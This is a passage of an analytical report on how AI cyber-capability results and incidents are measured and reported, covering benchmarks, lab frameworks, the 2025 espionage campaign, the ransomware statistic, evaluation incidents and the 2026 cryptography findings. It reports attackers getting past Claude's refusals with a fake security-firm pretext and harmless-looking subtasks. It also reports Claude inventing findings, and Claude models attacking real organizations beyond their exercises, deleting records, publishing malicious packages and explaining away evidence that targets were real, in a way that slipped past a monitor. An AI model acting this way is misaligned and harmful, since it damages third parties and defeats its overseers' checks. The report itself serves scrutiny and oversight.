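Cheng and colleagues also report results in dollars. Their smart contract test uses 12 programs that manage cryptocurrency, all of which real thieves had already robbed. In a simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. The dollar total depends on how much money happened to be in those contracts, so one or two rich ones can decide the ranking, even though the figure sounds like a measure of damage.

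Outsiders can't easily repeat most of these tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the system card's best results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It adds that this is common among AI companies.

### Simulated networks

An exploit for one program is only part of most attacks. Intruders also have to find their way through a network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Testers measure these skills with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a goal such as stealing a particular file.

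Outside partners tested an early version of Mythos Preview on several private ranges. It was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The ranges had typical weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, but no active defenses, little monitoring and slow responses. Anthropic therefore concluded only that the model can on its own attack small company networks "with weak security posture". Including the condition in the same sentence as the claim makes it harder to leave out when others repeat the claim.

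The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has two ranges called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the average share of steps it completes, so a model can score well without finishing an attack. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received took over Cooling Tower completely in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten times. AISI describes the ranges' machines, services and vulnerabilities but mentions no defenders, so a model can probably try one noisy attack after another without getting locked out.

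The number of attempts also changes the score. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and counts one as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass such a range with a probability of 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, but would score 10% on a test that counts single attempts. Repeated attempts are realistic if nobody is watching and failure has no consequences, but the single-attempt figure is more accurate against an alert defender.

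CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, uses similar multi-stage tasks and gives credit only for complete success on a single attempt. Several labs have published results, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the numbers are comparable. Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which are older or less specialized, scored zero.

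### The newest model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. This result can sound modest or impressive, because it can be correctly described as scoring 8.3 percentage points higher, finding 10% more vulnerabilities, or missing 44% fewer. A reader who has both original percentages can work out any of these figures.

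The test measures whether a model can find flaws, not whether it can exploit them. It also uses flaws that are already public, so some successes could again come from memory. Two other claims from the launch avoid that problem. An unnamed security firm said that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox. Both statements come from organizations that Anthropic chose to quote.

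Most people can't use these abilities directly. The public version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocks exploit writing and passes such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the previous Mythos with all safeguards off, and says its public version, Fable 5.1, performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on attack tasks because the filters were triggered so often. The unfiltered score is right for judging what could happen if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards, which Anthropic calls "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It would overstate what any customer can do with the public version.

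### What the capability levels require

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model carries out operations completely on its own, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access. In September, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, saying the model was getting closer to Tier 2 but had not yet shown any novel offensive capability.

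Whether a model meets the Tier 2 definition depends partly on what counts as novel. One of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitBench used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of the benchmark, and another expert had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee says the model carried it out flawlessly, without any public information about the technique. But Carlini and colleagues think the model's exploits generally use well-understood building blocks and that only the combinations are new. They point out that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. Mythos Preview had arguably met the novelty part of the definition by May if a new combination counts, but very few human experts would meet it if only a new class of attack does. The definition leaves this open, so Anthropic has a lot of freedom in placing its own models.

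No test score automatically moves a model into Tier 2. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, considers outside testers' results and makes the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls similar judgments under Anthropic's separate policy on catastrophic risks "a function of vibes", because the numbers go up with every model and Anthropic then decides whether they have crossed a threshold. He draws his examples from biology and automated research, and he thinks most of the decisions are good. His complaint also applies to the cyber tiers, because nobody outside the company can say in advance which result would put a model in Tier 2.

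The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two cyber levels. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical includes models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

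The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber capability level as the point at which a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches that level. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold in November 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the capability level.

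The three companies' labels are therefore not interchangeable. Mythos 5.1 can find flaws and write exploits for them without help, which sounds a lot like OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic puts the model in the lower of its two tiers. A journalist who compared only the labels might conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

The level also doesn't fully determine what a lab does. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its cyber abilities, but noted that its catastrophic-risk policy did not require this. The company added safeguards to Fable 5.1 that go beyond what "Tier 1" might suggest. In both cases, the company's actions are better evidence of its concern than the formal rating.

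### How weak tests make a model look safer

A score that is too low can lead a lab to release a model without the safeguards it needs, yet it draws less criticism than an inflated score because the model seems harmless.

In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 did not reach its High threshold for cyber capability. That same month, the security company XBOW put GPT-5 into its own automated hacking system and reported that the system's performance more than doubled. XBOW sells this system, so it benefits if people believe that the right tools bring out abilities a model's developer missed. It also compared GPT-5 with the models it had used before, not with OpenAI's threshold, so both companies could be right. Still, the case shows that a developer's tests can be a poor guide to what a skilled outsider will get from a model a week after release.

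XBOW later tested Mythos Preview and five other models and published the results as odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Odds exaggerate differences between good models. For example, when the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, the odds more than double, from 4 to 9. Epoch AI converted the odds back to percentages before using them.

In the spring of 2026, some commentators underestimated Mythos Preview relative to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, saying the two were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had received a much stronger version. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

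Epoch AI then combined about 15 benchmarks, including harder new ones such as ExploitBench, into a single index. On this index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). The uncertainty is large, but the harder tests showed a difference that the easier ones had not. A lab that reports a tie should therefore say how close both models came to the maximum score.

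Small details of a test can also lower a model's score. In ExploitBench, models sometimes stop before using all 300 turns. When the test software told Mythos 5.1 to keep trying, as any attacker could, its average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 abilities. A short time limit can also make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind when both had six hours.

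The Firefox test understated Sonnet 4.6's ability to write exploits. The model did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognized those two as the best candidates, spent its effort on them and failed, and that removing them led it to explore the others. If so, its original score depended as much on its choice of target as on its ability to write an exploit.

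Simple mistakes can lower scores too. While preparing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found that its software had rejected some correct solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

### Why "not found" needs a statement of effort

A lab that reports finding nothing should say how much effort it put into the search. Carlini and colleagues, for example, report running Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000, and getting several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old crash. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

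Suppose one run in a thousand finds a particular flaw. A lab that stops after 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999^100 = 0.905), and after a thousand runs the chance of missing it is still 37%. A lab with a model as capable as Mythos Preview but a tenth of the budget could therefore honestly report that its model found no serious flaws in OpenBSD.

The same arithmetic applies to the models that failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. Ten failures make it unlikely that a model can take over the network reliably, but it might still succeed once in 20 attempts, which might be enough for a patient attacker.

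A useful negative report on Paperboat might say that a lab gave its newest model the source code, ran it 200 times for up to two hours each, and found no way for a visitor without an account to run code on the server. The report would be stronger if the lab had first planted ten known flaws in a copy of the program and the same setup had found eight. Readers would then know that the search could find flaws of that kind, and roughly how many it might miss.

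A report should also state whether the model was still improving when the test ended. The early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated network of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic called the outside testers' results a lower bound because performance was still rising when the model reached its limit on the amount of text it could process. A stronger version later took over Cooling Tower, which may not be the same industrial network, since Anthropic didn't name its testers. Even so, the April failure came from an unfinished model that had used up its budget, so it didn't establish a fixed limit on what Mythos Preview could do.

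## Reports of AI-run attacks and the part marketing plays in them

A test score is only indirect evidence of what a model could do to real targets. After someone uses a model to break into real organizations, investigators can measure the damage. But most of the evidence is in the lab's records, and the lab chooses how much to publish.

### What makes an attack severe

Suppose criminals use a model to attack 40 schools that run Paperboat, get into three, and copy pupils' records from one. Readers need all three numbers, because "AI attacks 40 schools" would be true even if every attempt had failed. They also need to know what the records contained and how much of the work the model did.

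The model's share of the work is the hardest part to measure. If it sent 950 of the 1,000 commands in the attack, its share by that count is 95%. But a person may still have made most of the important decisions by choosing which schools to attack, writing the software that ran the model and approving each break-in.

Outsiders can check parts of such a report if it includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses the attackers used, hashes of their files and the domains that received the stolen data. Other schools can search their logs for these traces, and a match helps confirm the attack and may reveal a victim who hadn't noticed. But outsiders can learn little from indicators about how much of the attack the AI carried out, because a server's log looks much the same whether a person, a script or a model sent the request. To check that, they need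 the model's transcripts or an independent reviewer who has read them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and persuaded the model that it was helping legitimate security firms test their defenses. The attackers' software also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

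The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers got into about one target in six. They stole data from some of the victims, but Anthropic doesn't say how much or describe any harm that followed.

The best-known figure is that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the "total effort"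 across the whole campaign, but it doesn't define effort or say whether it counted building the attack software.

Anthropic's main evidence for this autonomy is speed. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. However, an ordinary script can work that fast, and the attackers had conventional software that tracked progress and started each phase. The speed therefore shows that the attack was heavily automated, but not that Claude made the decisions. Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human. This is better evidence of what Claude was doing, but it doesn't give a percentage either.

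Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, so some of the work that looked automated still needed a person. Counting break-ins from Claude's own reports would also give too high a number. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the evidence.

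### What critics said about the 80–90%

Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably inflated the model's autonomy and played down the human work. They thought the case mostly confirmed what security professionals already knew, that AI tools make attacks faster. The technology journalist Carly Page found experts divided over whether the AI's share of the work was 80%, 50% or far less, but they agreed that the next such campaign might be harder to stop.

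Outsiders could not settle the question from the report, which contains no indicators of compromise. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, so some defenders may have received indicators privately. Anthropic had good reason not to name the victims, but publishing the attackers' server addresses would probably have done less harm, since the group already knew Anthropic had banned its accounts.

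The report answers some of the criticism. Anthropic called the operation "highly sophisticated" but acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. It argued that this made the case more worrying, because less skilled groups could copy the method. That is a reasonable argument, but it bases the severity on the attack's scale and low cost rather than its technique. Anthropic also conceded that it could see only how people used Claude, yet it wrote, without offering evidence, that the case probably reflected how attackers were using other companies' models.

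Later events make a largely automated attack easier to believe. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations during security exercises without anyone directing them, as described below. But these were newer models, so the incidents can't confirm a percentage for September 2025. Anthropic also seems to be tracking many more groups now. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalog of malware research, links to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report and lists 37 group labels for it. However, the labels come from Anthropic itself, and the number of groups doesn't show how much work the model did for any of them.

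The campaign very probably happened, and Anthropic's restrained count of successes makes its account more credible. The 80–90% figure is best read as the company's own estimate, based on a measure it didn't define.

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Two of its authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells an AI product for measuring cyber risk.

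The paper's own tables reveal where the number came from. One lists eight groups that supposedly used AI, with their attacks:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

Another table lists ten groups year by year. Its 2024 figures for the same eight groups add up to the same total, although the figures for two of them, ALPHV and BlackBasta, are swapped. The other two groups, Play and Medusa, had 340 and 199 attacks that year:

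2,272 + 340 + 199 = 2,811

The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded attacks in 2023 and 2024, and 2,272 ÷ 2,811 is 80.83%. That percentage is therefore the share of ten groups' attacks in 2024 that eight of them carried out. The total leaves out attacks by any other group. The heading of the longer table labels all ten groups "AI associated", and counting them all that way would have made the result 100%.

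The numerator has a worse problem because Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a group they believed used AI, whether or not AI played any part in that attack. A single use of AI unrelated to any attack could therefore make all of a group's attacks count as AI-driven.

The wording grew stronger as the claim spread. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the summary says AI "drives" 80% of them. According to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT Sloan then published a blog post whose title said that 80% of ransomware attacks now use AI. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data.

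The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) set out the main objections: the authors had published no dataset and no definition of "AI-enabled", cited CISA advisories that never mention AI, and described Emotet as AI-powered although the authorities had dismantled it years before. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods.

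Other data didn't support the 80% figure either. Gooding compared it with the 2025 threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which described criminals using AI for phishing messages and voice cloning. AI-run ransomware appeared in that report only as a laboratory demonstration. Verizon's 2025 study found ransomware in 44% of data breaches, but no evidence that AI was running it. These sources show that nobody had the evidence to put AI's share at 80%, but they don't prove the share was small, since investigators often can't see what tools a criminal used to write an e-mail.

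MIT Sloan had taken the paper offline by October 31, 2025, about six months after it was completed. Techzine reports that the school also gave the blog post a more neutral title.

### When Anthropic's own models attacked real systems

A lab that presents its models as safe has a reason to understate any attack they make without being asked. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the access.

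The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", putting more of the blame on the test setup than on the models' behavior. It argued that the models had been misinformed, had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and had pursued only the assigned task. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realized its target was real. On August 31, according to TechSpot, the company still called the incidents a "failure of operational security" but admitted that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

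Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from September 9, was much harsher. It called the incidents "serious" and more severe than anything in its earlier system cards. It also rated the behavior of each model on a scale from green to red:

| Model | What happened | Did the model stop? | Ratings for behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | No | One green, two yellow |
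| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials | No | Two red, one orange |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | Yes, after realizing that it was real | One green, one yellow, one orange |

In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 case as having the most serious impact. By September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. The two judgments are compatible because the first is about damage and the second is about how the model behaved. A single severity rating would have hidden this difference. However, Anthropic calls the colors subjective and doesn't define what separates yellow from orange.

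The company changed its grade mainly because the original had relied on the models' own explanations. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often, but it carried on until the researchers told it unambiguously that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

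The most encouraging fact in the July account was that the internal model stopped attacking. But when researchers reran it from points in its transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic also undercounted the incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

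Anthropic still limited its claims about how severe the incidents were. It found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, coordinated with others or pursued goals of their own, so it described the behavior as a worse form of known problems, not a new kind. It also tested the safeguards on its public models and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents. But one of its internal monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to classify them as not real.

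The July grade was too lenient, and some of the evidence against it was already in the July post. Opus 4.7 had recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued in all four runs, so a false belief about the internet can't explain its behavior. The post also didn't mention that the model had deleted records. But Anthropic looked for the incidents although no victim had complained, and it revised its grade within six weeks. It later corrected two details in the September assessment that had overstated the damage.

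### What outsiders could check

The strongest outside evidence came from the UK's AISI, which had run its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured test can't fully explain the model's conduct.

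AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. In Anthropic's own simulation of a flawed exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. If the newer model was only better at detecting tests, its lower rate of harm might not carry over to real systems.

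Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access to the other transcripts and to its staff. This allows a much closer check than the 2025 espionage report did. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

Some press coverage erred in the other direction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. That describes OpenAI's incident, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude already had an open connection.

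### How marketing distorts the numbers

A percentage without a proper denominator can make an incident look minor or a threat look huge. Anthropic's count of six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, which sounds reassuring. BTW Media warns against using the count this way, because the runs differed in model, setup and opportunity, and the review was a search for incidents rather than an experiment. AISI's nine out of 43 is 21%, which isn't a general rate for Mythos 5 either, but it shows how much the result depends on which runs are in the denominator.

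Announcements can also describe something as an attack when it had no victim. In 2025 the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and its researcher believed that criminals were already using it. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the samples were a prototype from New York University. ESET replied that its findings remained valid because this was still the first known case. The prototype shows that such software is possible, and a complete run cost only about $0.70 in AI fees. But it wasn't evidence of an attack, because it had harmed nobody.

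Surveys can also make fear look like evidence. Gooding describes one sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey offered no evidence that such attacks were happening.

Many of these reports end with a recommendation for something the publisher sells. Siegel and colleagues urged organizations to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, which is Safe Security's business. Anthropic argued in its espionage report that the abilities the attackers had misused also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and advised security teams to experiment with AI. A commercial interest doesn't make either recommendation wrong, and AI may well help defenders respond to attacks that move faster than people can.

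Exaggerating a threat does harm when it changes what people buy. Beaumont says real ransomware cases mostly start with stolen passwords and accounts that lack a second login step. A school that believed the 80% figure might spend its budget on an AI product and leave those accounts unprotected.

Readers who have seen enough of this marketing may start to distrust admissions too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and Tom's Hardware suggested that Anthropic might not have wanted OpenAI to get all the attention. The disclosure would be unusual marketing for the models' hacking skills, because Anthropic stressed that they had used basic techniques against weak passwords and unprotected systems and had found no complex flaws, though a story about a model that can hack companies does advertise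 its power.

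## The December 2026 cryptography findings: stating severity without details

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld the methods, whereas Anthropic's espionage report had at least described the kinds of organizations the attackers targeted. Outsiders had to judge the severity of the cryptography findings mostly from the wording of a few official statements.

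### The announcements

On December 2, the US National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should withstand a future quantum computer. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. The same day, it published a more reassuring statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for faster migration.

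Britain confirmed the discovery on December 3. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

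On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptographic weaknesses that researchers at the two labs had separately found while testing unreleased models. The researchers had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. The labs said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. News reports on December 6, such as *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), still did not name an algorithm.

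### Do the official statements conflict?

| Who | Wording | When | Harm to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, December 2 | "a significant threat", alongside quantum computing | No date given | Systems "protecting sensitive information" |
| Three US agencies, December 2 | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Now | Users of the affected cryptography |
| NCSC, December 3 | "no immediate threat" | Now | Anyone |
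| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Now | The public |

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American statements. But the statements address different questions. The NSA was writing to people who protect classified information, which foreign intelligence services want and which may have to stay secret for decades. It also described the discoveries as a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so we can't tell from its sentence how serious they would be on their own. The Rupture Brief quotes the warning without that phrase, which makes the discoveries sound worse.

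The reassurances are also narrower than they sound. The statement that the NSA published with the other two agencies gives only a "current assessment", and a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be one or the other. It might be immediate but narrow, such as an attack that a rich government could already afford against a few valuable targets, or it might affect everyone, but only in several years. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) describes the British prime minister's office as believing the danger is neither imminent nor pervasive, which is a stronger claim because it rules out both possibilities.

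The labs' phrase "to the public" does not rule out a threat to governments. Whitehouse said more explicitly that the discovery would remain "the domain of national security". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he told people not to worry about their bank accounts.

All four statements would be true of an attack that a few governments, but not criminals, could afford now or soon, and also of an attack that nobody can afford yet. Vladi Sassone, a cybersecurity professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, understood the weaknesses to be theoretical, with no practical use at present because of cost and other technical obstacles.

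### Why CVSS and CVE records fit badly

Elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA are the two systems behind most web encryption. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer chooses a secret number and calculates a public key from it. The public key is safe to share because working backwards to the secret should take too long, about 2^128 operations for P-256, a widely used curve. A mathematical discovery could reduce that number by a little or a lot.

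Suppose an attacker has a million computers that each perform about a billion (2^30) operations per second. The amounts of work below are examples, since the real figure is secret.

| Work to recover one key | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2^128 operations | 10 quadrillion years |
| 2^100 operations | 37 million years |
| 2^80 operations | 36 years |
| 2^75 operations | 13 months |
| 2^60 operations | 18 minutes |

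Cryptographers could call P-256 "broken" in any row after the first, but only the last two or three rows would concern anyone else. CVSS does not measure how much computation an attack needs. A flaw that lets an attacker on the network read and forge messages without an account or anyone's help scores 7.4 with Attack Complexity set to High, whether breaking each key takes 13 months or 36 years.

A CVE record has to name an affected product, but thousands of suppliers build algorithms like P-256 into browsers, phones, servers and chips. No single maintainer can confirm the rating or release a patch, and the only complete fix is to replace the algorithm everywhere.

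The severity also depends on how long the data must stay secret, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the NSA. Suppose an attack will become affordable in eight years and a school needs three years to replace its encryption. Messages the school sends during those three years will stay secret for five to eight years, which is long enough for an exam timetable but not for a pupil's medical notes.

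Nobody can forge a digital signature until the attack works, but some devices check their software updates with a signature algorithm that is hard or impossible to change. Anyone buying a device like this to use for 15 years has to consider whether the attack will work within that time.

### What outsiders can rely on

The joint statement leaves open whether the two labs found the same weakness. If they did so separately, a mistake is much less likely, but if they attacked different algorithms, neither result confirms the other. The labs are also withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check whether one lab knew about the other's work. The separate discoveries are better evidence that other capable labs could find such weaknesses too, and the joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs."

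The governments' confirmation is strong evidence that the discovery is real, since the NSA and the NCSC employ expert cryptographers and Whitehouse called it valid without qualification. It is weaker evidence about severity, because the three reassurances are not three independent opinions. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, and the American agencies consulted the companies when making their assessment.

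The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from weaknesses in other countries' cryptography. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency had known about this weakness for years. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against this, but he might not know everything the NSA knows. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

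The labs' plans are more informative than their reassurance because carrying them out costs money. Both labs are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of "several years out", with critical systems finishing earlier. Britain still asks organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. In the United States, a June executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

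The labs evidently take the weaknesses seriously. But their deadline doesn't show when an attack will become practical, because an AI lab is an obvious target for foreign spies and can probably update its software faster than a power company. Official deadlines may also move earlier. NIST (2026) called for organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, and Soghoian notes that the agency plans to publish an earlier schedule for retiring the older algorithms.

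### How guesses filled the gap

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library for the programming language Go, published his interpretation of the NSA's notice the same day. The agency had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He considered RSA and P-384 possible stopgaps.

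Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices even without a new attack. The list alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has broken P-256. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. By December 4, int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, described a consensus that the curve was significantly weaker than believed, but had "no idea" by how much.

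Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, was more cautious. He told the Science Media Centre on December 3 that the cause could be a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better quantum algorithm, or better quantum error correction, which would let a smaller quantum computer break the cryptography. Only an efficient attack that runs on ordinary computers would be urgent, and he saw nothing public that made any of the three more likely. The joint statement has since made error correction unlikely, because that would be an advance in quantum computing, not a weakness in the cryptography's mathematics.

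People also disagreed about RSA. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He described what was at risk as "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But according to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the labs' research had not broken RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. Both could be right, because Prince was advising people what to assume, and an attack can weaken an algorithm without breaking it. Wang cites the Financial Times for the broader claim that the discovery does not affect RSA at all.

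The difference matters to anyone who can't upgrade soon. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance treats RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible temporary measure. A company that followed Prince's advice literally would see little point in using such keys.

Anthropic also caused confusion by publishing a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematical basis of the new post-quantum standards, on November 30. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to that research, but the NCSC said the next day that the two were separate. A reader who missed the correction might distrust the algorithms that the NSA was recommending.

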